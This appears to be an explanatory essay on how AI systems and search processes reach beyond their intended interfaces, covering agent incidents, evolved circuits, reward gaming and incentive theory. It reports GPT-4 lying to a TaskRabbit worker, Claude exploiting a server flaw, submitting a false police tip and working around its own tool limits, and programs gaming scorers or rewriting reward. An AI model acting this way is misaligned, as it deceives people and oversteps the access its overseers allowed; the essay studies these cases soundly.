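An agent that runs a business needs people or machines to handle the goods. In spring 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers in the office chat, and staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves at its request. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time gave them a made-up account to pay into. It once wrote that it would deliver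 orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Newer models did better in a later phase of the project.

AI systems have also recruited people for single tasks. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, with researchers operating the website on its behalf. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have impaired vision. Since February 2026, a site called RentAHuman has let AI agents book people for errands more directly.

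A person who runs an errand for an AI agent, such as collecting a parcel, acts on its output much as a DeepMind employee did when placing AlphaGo's stones. But the employee could see the whole board, while the person running the errand sees only one step of what the agent is doing and may have no way to tell whether the rest is harmless.

### Proteins designed by a language model

In laboratory work, a language model's output can determine which new molecules people make. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape affects what the protein can attach to. Each position in the chain usually holds one of 20 amino acids, so specifying it takes about 4.3 bits. A chain of 60 takes about 259 bits, which is less than half of what one player's moves in a game of Go can carry but enough to pick out one chain from about 10⁷⁸.

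General-purpose GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). OpenAI tested the designs in two rounds of laboratory experiments with the protein company Onava. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures.

In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for those shapes and chose candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) showed binding, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19 per cent success rate, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate.

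In the second round, the GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing proteins. They produced 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 (70 per cent) bound their targets. Of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66 per cent) still bound their targets.

OpenAI also reported results on MotifBench, a benchmark scored by computer. On it, 43.7 per cent of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. The laboratory results are better evidence of physical effects. In an earlier project with Retro Biosciences that used a specialised protein model, OpenAI cautioned that computer scores for such models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean a model is more useful in the real world.

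A general-purpose language model can therefore determine a physical object's structure in fine detail without controlling any equipment. In these experiments, people set the goal and a laboratory did the physical work. If a laboratory automatically made every design and returned the measurements to the model, the model could go through many rounds of design without a person deciding what to make next.

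### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also acted on the outside world when nobody wanted them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

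The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and adding that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

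The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The direct physical effect was a changed record on a computer. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted hours of work on a case with a real victim and a grieving family, as the police department complained.

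Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and it considered only the incidents it had found so far. The Philadelphia police did confirm that the false tip went no further than the website's records.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip required little more than a browser that could submit forms and a poor choice of example task. A model that could only read pages could not have submitted one, however poor its judgement.

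The model's output also passed through software that its developers did not control. Anthropic decided what the browser could do, but whether a false tip reached a detective depended on how the tip website sorted its submissions. Developers who connect a model to the open web can't know what every site will do with the text it receives.

### Permissions and intelligence

The false tip fits an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They distinguish capability from power and argue that people's power comes from their tools, not from raw intelligence. A very capable system would then have only as much power as people let it have. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI through auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires.

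Stockfish supports their view, since its skill at chess did not enable it to edit a file. So does the small model that sent the police a false tip because it had permission to submit forms. But a system also needs the ability to bring about the outcomes its permissions allow, and ability matters more as permissions widen. A device that sent random valid requests to the heating controller would soon try all 55 of them. Random text sent to a command line would almost always produce an error, so what a system achieves there depends on its skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, before reasoning training, some models made too little progress on a command-line task to exploit the task at all.

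A capable system may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In the first kind of incident Anthropic reported, Claude had access to a website and used a flaw in the website's software to run commands on the server. Least privilege works only as well as the software that enforces it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore most convincing when that software is simple, such as a program that accepts only legal chess moves, and less convincing for a browser connected to millions of sites that other people maintain.

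Critics of the essay doubt that people will keep control so easily. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical forum post, Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. In a separate essay with the same title, oliviahelens rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies.

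The history of Dots gives a more practical reason for doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI offered them only to Pro subscribers. In December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and enabled them by default for Enterprise customers. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Plus users in the United States also gained a feature for making purchases within ChatGPT with their approval, and Dots could sign in to websites through password managers. OpenAI was competing with Meta's agent, Muse, at the time. An agent is more useful if it can sign in and pay, so companies have a reason to offer more access and users have a reason to grant it.

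Requiring the user to approve each action slows an agent down, but this check will probably become less effective as the user gets used to it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is a serious mistake. The user will see a serious mistake about once every twenty days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless requests. By then, many people would have stopped reading the requests carefully or looked for a setting that turns them off.

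Companies sometimes restrict a model's access or delay its release. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI delayed the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots, which gave the existing GPT-6 Astra access to people's accounts.

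Users can restrict access too. Anthropic recommends running its browser agent in a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This follows the principle of least privilege and would prevent many of the worst mistakes. It also means the agent can't pay a bill from the user's bank account or book a doctor's appointment through the clinic's website.

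## Inputs and outputs that designers did not intend

An AI system may have inputs and outputs that nobody meant to give it, so blocking a known route, such as a browser agent's access to a bank account, may not fully confine it. In the 1990s, researchers who had computers breed electronic circuits by trial and error came across several of these unintended inputs and outputs. The conditions in which this happened are a guide to when an AI system might find one.

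### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, an engineer then at the University of Sussex, wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Designers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to do without them. His test board connected ten transistors through about 1,500 electronic switches, and a genetic algorithm chose which switches to close. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores each one, and makes new designs by recombining and randomly altering the best. To score a design, Layzell's computer set the switches and measured the real circuit's output.

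The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles a second. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give a scoring rule that amounts to

score = a + k · (f₁/f₂) · (T − |T − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency over two milliseconds, f₁ and f₂ the lowest and highest frequencies in that time, T the target and k a constant. The ratio f₁/f₂ rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f equals T. Layzell added the term a because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to start from. With a in the formula, even a circuit that amplified noise scored something. At 60 Hz or below, the score was a alone, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell didn't want to count the hum as oscillation.

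Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, high enough for such a faint signal to register. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was earthed.

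The formula does not depend on where a signal comes from, so a circuit that received an oscillation could compete with one that generated it. The rule excluded the stray signal that Layzell had thought of, but not another one. Because of an editing error, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) credited the researchers with making the aerial, and the journal printed a correction saying that the circuits had made it.

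Other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways just as hard to foresee. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because current leaked away through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again only after the computer set the switches again in the original order, and then they worked whether the iron was on or off.

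### Thompson's tone discriminator

Layzell was following up work by Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone on a chip that software can rewire. He used 100 of the chip's cells and allowed no clock or other timing component. Many people thought the task impossible, because each cell passes a signal on within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time such slow tones in any obvious way. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The computer tested 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each, and the best one looked perfect by about generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took about 250,000 tests, or two weeks of measurement.

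To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many constant as he could without harming the circuit, which left 32. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit diagram, which is the chip's interface at a small scale, left out some of the routes signals took.

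Retellings tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs and robots, that it worked only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it was exposed to during evolution and made small errors at the hotter and colder temperatures he tried. However, Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, calls this range small by conventional standards. When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in that population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

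Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because he scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below a threshold, so a circuit slightly better than its parents got no higher score. Similarly, trial and error will probably find an unintended channel much more easily if using it a little already improves the score a little.

### Pask's ear

The oldest of these devices used no computer. In the late 1950s, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Since iron conducts better than the solution, an established thread carried more current and tended to survive. As a reward, Pask supplied more current, which allowed more growth.

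*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) recounts a memory of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer. One night in 1956 or 1957, the two men tested whether the dish could learn to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and Pask, watching the threads, said the dish was "growing an ear". He later reported that a dish could learn to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day, and that other dishes learned to detect magnetism or acidity.

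Pask and Beer's dish is weaker evidence than the Sussex experiments. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded it, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. *Adaptive growth processes*, a later conference paper, presents a simple computational model of how sound detection could emerge from a uniform solution, but a model can't confirm that it did. Pask and Beer also wanted an ear and rewarded the dish for responding to sound, leaving open only how the threads would detect it, whereas nobody had intended Layzell's circuits to receive radio.

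### New words and new letters

Cariani (1998) distinguishes devices that learn to use fixed sensors better from devices that build new ones. Bird and colleagues compare sensor readings to letters of the alphabet, so that a robot learning with fixed sensors can form new words, while a device that grows a sensor adds a letter. The Khepera, a small research robot, has 16 sensors with 1,024 possible readings each, and learning changes only what the robot does with those readings. Pask's was the only artefact Cariani knew of that had found its own sensors, and Bird and Layzell count the evolved radio as the second.

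If a device's sensors don't supply the information a task requires, Cariani argues, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem." This argument is close to the data-processing inequality and has the same limitation, because information can also arrive through training. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that had to follow a trail of food and stop where it ended. They had no sensor for the end, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. In one run, an organism evolved to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The scores of earlier generations had depended on the trail's length, although the organism's sensors never registered it.

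A system can also learn about new parts of the world through sensors it already has. Cariani gives the example of a Geiger counter, which turns radiation into clicks that people can hear. For a language model (case C), a user who reports a thermometer reading does much the same. The model receives only text, but that text depends on the temperature of a room. A fixed set of letters therefore does not determine in advance what the messages can be about, as long as a person or device can write them.

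### Why a simulation has no radio waves

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor, and can include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant. If the programmer leaves out radio waves, no simulated circuit can receive them. When Layzell simulated his evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real board, they did not oscillate.

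Evolving circuits in simulation can still give ingenious results. Layzell describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a billionth of a second. The oscillator produced a slow 4 kHz signal by combining two fast oscillations of nearly the same frequency. A human designer might well not have thought of this method, but it used only what was already in the simulation. In Bird and colleagues' terms, the oscillator was a new word made from existing letters. They add that researchers disagree about whether computation alone can ever produce a new letter.

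There is a gap in the argument that self-play cannot give a Go program a sensor for the physical world because its training takes place on a simulated board. Programmers fix a simulation's possible interactions in advance, but they don't always know what all of those interactions are. When the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual swimmers in the 1990s, some of them twitched small body parts very fast, which made errors in the simulated physics add up and push the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

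Sims could correct such errors once he saw them, but a correction may leave another gap open. In another project in Lehman and colleagues' collection, physicists asked an algorithm for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The next results broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

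### A winning move very far away

A simulation also runs on a real computer, alongside other programs. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. Most students entered programs that searched through possible moves. One entered an evolved neural network that took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move, in an encoding that allowed extremely large values.

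An evolved network won many board games by immediately playing a move very far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network didn't need to represent anything about computer memory for this to happen, because evolution kept the networks that won and playing distant moves led to wins.

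The network stayed within its interface, since it only named a square on an infinite board. The effect came from how other people's software handled that output, much as the effect of a one-bit output depends on what people have connected to it. AlphaZero's interface would have prevented this particular effect, because none of its outputs corresponds to a point a billion lines away.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an algorithm that evolved repairs for faulty programs. It scored each candidate by comparing the candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring program, with nothing left to compare against, gave every candidate a perfect score. The candidates were supposed to affect their scores only through their output, but they could also delete files on the computer that ran them.

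Software can also have unintended inputs. The biologist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He succeeded only when he compared the organisms with their ancestors as they ran, instead of relying on a separate test.

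These stories don't show how common such discoveries are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results, received 90 and published a selection. The number of runs in Layzell's experiment is known, but Bird and Layzell report only that "some" circuits received radio signals.

### What the discoveries required

In all of these cases, the search ran many trials on the actual device or program that had the unintended property, and the score rose when a trial used that property. Layzell's algorithm could find the radio signals because it tested real circuits in a room full of computers, and it kept the circuits that picked up the signals because a received signal scored nearly as well as a generated one.

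The frozen Go program (case A) met neither condition with respect to the physical world, since its reward depended only on the moves, whatever else its chips did. Bird and Layzell's conditions lead to the same conclusion. They say a device can form new sensors only if it is in the physical world, its components have no fixed roles, and those components are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. AlphaZero's chips are in the physical world, but engineers gave every component a fixed role and tried hard to make the chips insensitive to disturbances. When training changes one of AlphaZero's parameters, the same hardware multiplies by a different number, whereas changing a bit in Thompson's experiment changed the wiring of a circuit.

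AlphaZero's training allowed 800 simulated continuations per move, however long they took. A small change to this rule could let physical facts affect the training. If each player had a fixed amount of time instead, the speed of the machine would affect who won.

During self-play, a Go program interacts with the software that applies the rules. If that software contained an error, millions of games would give training a good chance of finding it, and the program might learn to win in ways the rules of Go don't allow. After training, the frozen program could still exploit the error in any match that used the same software, but it could no longer find new errors.

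The Go program that keeps learning from people (case B) is in contact with its opponents and with whatever software they use, and its score depends on how they respond. Both conditions hold for any effect of its moves that makes an opponent play worse, but not for effects that leave the result of the game unchanged, such as a change in what an opponent does the next day. If a game takes half an hour, playing 250,000 games one after another, as many as Thompson's tests, would take 14 years, although a program on a popular website could play thousands at once.

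For language models, the conditions hold most clearly in software. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that involve running real programs, and a scoring program that rewards an unintended solution will reinforce it, as happened with the missing files. This is consistent with the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which found that such training made models game their tasks more often.

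### Learning on real hardware

A system that learned from measurements of physical equipment could, like Layzell's algorithm, come to use physical effects that its designers did not intend. Suppose a program tunes a chemical reactor and its reward comes from a sensor. Training can favour anything that raises the reading, including a vibration that disturbs the sensor, whether or not the reaction improves. The program doesn't need a separate output for vibration if changing the pump speed causes it.

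Removing an output also may not stop a system from producing the same effect another way. In another experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers disabled the command that opened and closed a robot arm's gripper, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

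To make circuits less dependent on one set of conditions, Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding it for working on all of them. A design that relied on one chip's quirks would then score poorly. But this works only for conditions that the tests vary, and ten chips in one laboratory would all be exposed to the same radio signals.

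Braccini (2024) reports in *Metasensor* that little work has been done on evolving artificial sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because most robots can't change the physical material of their sensors. The best evidence about unintended physical channels therefore still comes from small circuits that a search algorithm could rewire directly, which are very different from a large neural network running on conventional chips.

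### Reasoning in place of trials

A system that can reason may need fewer trials. The evolved network in Texas had to find distant moves by chance, whereas a language model has been trained on descriptions of programs crashing when they run out of memory. The language models that edited the game files instead of beating Stockfish could inspect the files and predict what a change would do, without learning from thousands of lost games.

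This works well for software because people have written down how most of it behaves, and because a command line reports errors as text. Physical side effects are much harder to work out. Layzell could measure his evolved oscillators directly, yet he and Bird could not say exactly how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Textbooks don't list such differences between individual components, so a reasoning system would have to measure them, which it could do only if some input depended on them.

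Computers emit physical signals that their designers did not intend, as those in Layzell's laboratory did. A language model trained on text about such signals has information that the frozen Go program could never have, but general information about electronics reveals little about the particular machine the model runs on. I therefore think reasoning matters far more for unintended channels in software than for those in hardware, because in software a model can often read the relevant facts and see the result of an attempt.

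Layzell's circuits came to receive radio signals only because earlier circuits had scored well by doing so. A system that plans, however, could use a channel that had never earned it any reward, if it expected the channel to help it achieve a goal.

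## Whether a system has a reason to influence anything beyond its task

Suppose a Go program is losing an online game when its opponent's internet connection fails, and the website awards it the win. The program's objective determines whether it has gained anything, and whether it would have had a reason to cause the failure if it could.

### Three kinds of objective

Some objectives are defined entirely within an abstract game. A Go program might look for the move that guarantees the best result under the rules, however well the opponent replies. A broken connection isn't a position in Go, so it has no value under this objective. Tiring the opponent wouldn't help either, because the guarantee must hold even against perfect play.

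Other systems maximise a reward signal that comes from outside them. If the website sends +1 whenever it records a win, the system receives the same reward whether the win came from brilliant play, the broken connection or an error in the website's records.

A goal can also concern the world itself, such as helping the opponent become a better player. The broken connection is then a setback, since it cuts the lesson short. Much of what people want from AI is of this sort and hard to express as a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that tasks such as answering emails or running a business come without a reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Such a goal already gives a system a reason to influence things outside its interface. An agent told to obtain a refund, for example, temporarily has a goal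 about somebody's bank balance.

During AlphaGo's self-play, winning and receiving reward were the same thing, because the software that applied the rules to a simulated board also produced the reward. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) argued that in real applications the reward comes from the environment, so the agent hijacks the mechanism that generates it. Russell thinks the standard theory is wrong to treat reward signals as the reward itself. He would treat a signal as a human action that gives information about the true reward. A system built that way would only lose information by hijacking the mechanism, much as a student who wants to know whether they understand a subject learns nothing by forging the exam result.

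### A reward maximiser at the chessboard

AIXI is the purest example of a system whose objective is a reward signal. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, splits each of its inputs into a regular part and a "credit", which is the reward. AIXI chooses the strategy p that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · C(p, q)

The sum runs over every computer program q that could be generating AIXI's inputs, given everything it has received so far. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and C(p, q) is the future credit p would earn if q were the true explanation. Shorter programs count for more. Nobody can build AIXI, because the sum is uncomputable, but people can use it to ask what an unlimited intelligence would do with this objective.

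AIXI starts without the rules of chess and has to learn them from what follows its moves. Hutter shows that if the opponent always plays perfectly, a version of the agent that has a correct model of its environment plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Against people, other strategies may get more reward.

Suppose a theory that includes facts about human beings is 1,000 bits longer than one that treats the opponent as a chess machine. The longer theory starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller, but if it predicts the opponent's replies better by an average of 0.1 bits per move, it catches up after 10,000 replies, or about 250 games. A usable theory of people is probably much longer than this example assumes, and would need proportionally more games to catch up. AIXI would eventually explain its inputs as coming from opponents who get tired, get annoyed and decide whether to play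 again.

The chess program would then rank its moves by all their consequences for future credit, with no preference for winning by good chess. A version of this argument circulated on internet forums adds that the program could send messages through its choice of moves, offering to help anybody who let it win more often, and that somebody might accept.

The general argument holds for AIXI if it plays enough games against people and keeps receiving credit. The bargain is less convincing because, by the data-processing inequality, AIXI can learn about people only from the information in their chess moves, which carry much more information about impatience than about language or politics. An AIXI confined to chess would probably learn to unsettle its opponents long before it could negotiate with them.

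### A test for incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to check for such motives without imagining a superintelligence. They draw a system's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision D, another is its utility U (the quantity it should maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. An instrumental control incentive on a fact X is a reason to change X because changing it is a route to utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows one if and only if it contains a path

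D → X → U

possibly with further steps in between. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions.

The path shows only that an incentive is possible. For it to be actual, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. On the right is the utility the system expects from its own policy. On the left, the system makes the same decision as before, but X takes the value it would have had under d.

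For instance, suppose a Go program has two moves that are equally good on the board, but one of them unsettles the opponent. The program wins 70 per cent of the time against an unsettled opponent and 60 per cent against a calm one, so the optimal policy plays the unsettling move. If it played that move but the opponent stayed as calm as the other move would have left them, it would win only 60 per cent of the time. Because the two win rates differ, the program has an incentive to control the opponent's mood. If mood didn't affect the result, the win rates would be the same and the program would have no such incentive, even if every good move happened to upset people.

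The test also distinguishes between what a system would benefit from controlling and what it can control. A recommender would benefit if its users had started out with more predictable opinions, but no arrow leads from the posts it shows to the opinions users held before seeing them.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and that someone has to know the causal relationships to draw them. Anyone diagramming Layzell's experiment beforehand would have left out the path from the circuit's design, through the radio signals it picked up, to its score.

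### The three systems under the test

For the frozen Go program (case A), the relevant diagram is the one for its training, because training determined its policy. Each move affected later positions, the positions determined the result, and the result determined the reward. No path ran through a person's mood, because no person took part. If the finished program plays someone online, its moves affect that person and the person's state affects the result, but no reward changes the program. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, says more generally that a system with a training cut-off only selects actions after deployment, whereas a continual learner also keeps learning what to aim for.

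The moves of the program that keeps learning from people (case B) can affect the opponent's state of mind, and through it the opponent's replies, the result and the reward. The program may therefore have an incentive to tire, confuse or discourage people. Its moves can also affect who comes back to play tomorrow, and weaker opponents mean more wins. The learning method is supposed to ignore this second effect if each game is a separate episode, because reward from later games then doesn't count towards today's moves.

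The incentives of a language model (case C) depend on the stage of training. While it learns to predict existing text, its predictions can't change that text, so they can't affect its score by changing the world. If people then rate its answers, an answer can affect its rating by changing the reader's beliefs.

Suppose developers train a model to recommend and explain Go moves, and KataGo, a Go program, scores the recommendations. The reward then depends on KataGo's evaluation, not on whether any reader believes the explanation. If users give the score instead, the model can earn reward by making a bad move sound good. The text going in and out could be identical in both cases, so the interface alone doesn't determine what the model has a reason to influence.

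### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

Everitt and colleagues' test describes optimal policies, but a real system has whatever policy its training produced. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained systems generally won't aim at reward.

Turner's example is an AI that people train by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button weren't among those computations, so the presses don't strengthen such thoughts. If the AI later works out what the button does, its training has given it no inclination to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

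One reply is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Turner accepts that the theoretical agent AIXI maximises reward, but doubts that reinforcement learning will produce anything like it.

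The essay is about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly after each reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is most plausibly the target in systems that plan.

AlphaZero plans, but its search contains only legal moves, and its own network predicts the opponent's likely replies. The search can't include a line in which the opponent falls asleep, even if that would help AlphaZero win. The frozen program therefore has no plan to affect anything off the board, whether Turner or Gwern is right about reward.

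Many systems don't plan at all. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell said that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent have no representation of their objective. One kind learns to estimate the value of each action, and the other adjusts its behaviour directly. Training optimises both for reward, but the reward isn't represented in the agent, so it can't scheme to get more reward or consider whether its objective is wrong.

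Turner's argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before they are trained with rewards. A model may therefore already produce reasoning about what will score well, which further training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce systems that seek reward for its own sake. The evidence on outright tampering supports him so far. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to game a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

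A system can also overstep without pursuing reward, because it persists with its task, as in the website incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026.

### Influence learned without a plan

None of these objections rules out influence that training favours by accident. The Go program that learns from people could come to confuse them without representing confusion. Suppose it uses AlphaZero's search, which doesn't model confusion in an opponent. Its network still learns from games against people to estimate who will win. If people tend to make mistakes in a certain kind of position, the network's estimate of the program's chances there rises, and the search steers towards such positions.

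In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a learning system changes its own future inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by changing its readership until prediction is easy. It has an incentive to change its readership whenever doing so would improve its performance. That incentive is hidden if the learning method wouldn't discover it even with unlimited training, for instance because the method uses only immediate results.

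To test whether such incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a game against its own past self. The reward at each step was:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and agents with a simple learning method nearly always learned to defect.

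The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate collected the later benefits, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. The reward was unchanged, and each agent's own learning was still based only on its immediate reward.

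Short-sighted learning wasn't fully reliable even without the copying. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another standard method, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The same could happen with Go if a company ran twenty versions of the program that learns from people, each with its own regular opponents, and kept copying the versions that won most. A version whose style drove strong players away would win more of its remaining games, so the company would copy it, even though each version learns only from the game it is playing.

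Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. They ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed the readership and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the technique led to more change among those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, but to less among weaker ones. This fits the idea that a system must be fairly good at its task before it can exploit an incentive to change its readers. But the researchers built the possibility of changing readers into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change.

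Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that click-maximising algorithms on social media have already learned to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Experiments on real feeds support one step in this argument, that a feed can change its users. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Increasing or decreasing the amount of content hostile to democracy or to the other party shifted users' feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Gauthier and colleagues reported a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic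 or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more active, and their views on some political subjects became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

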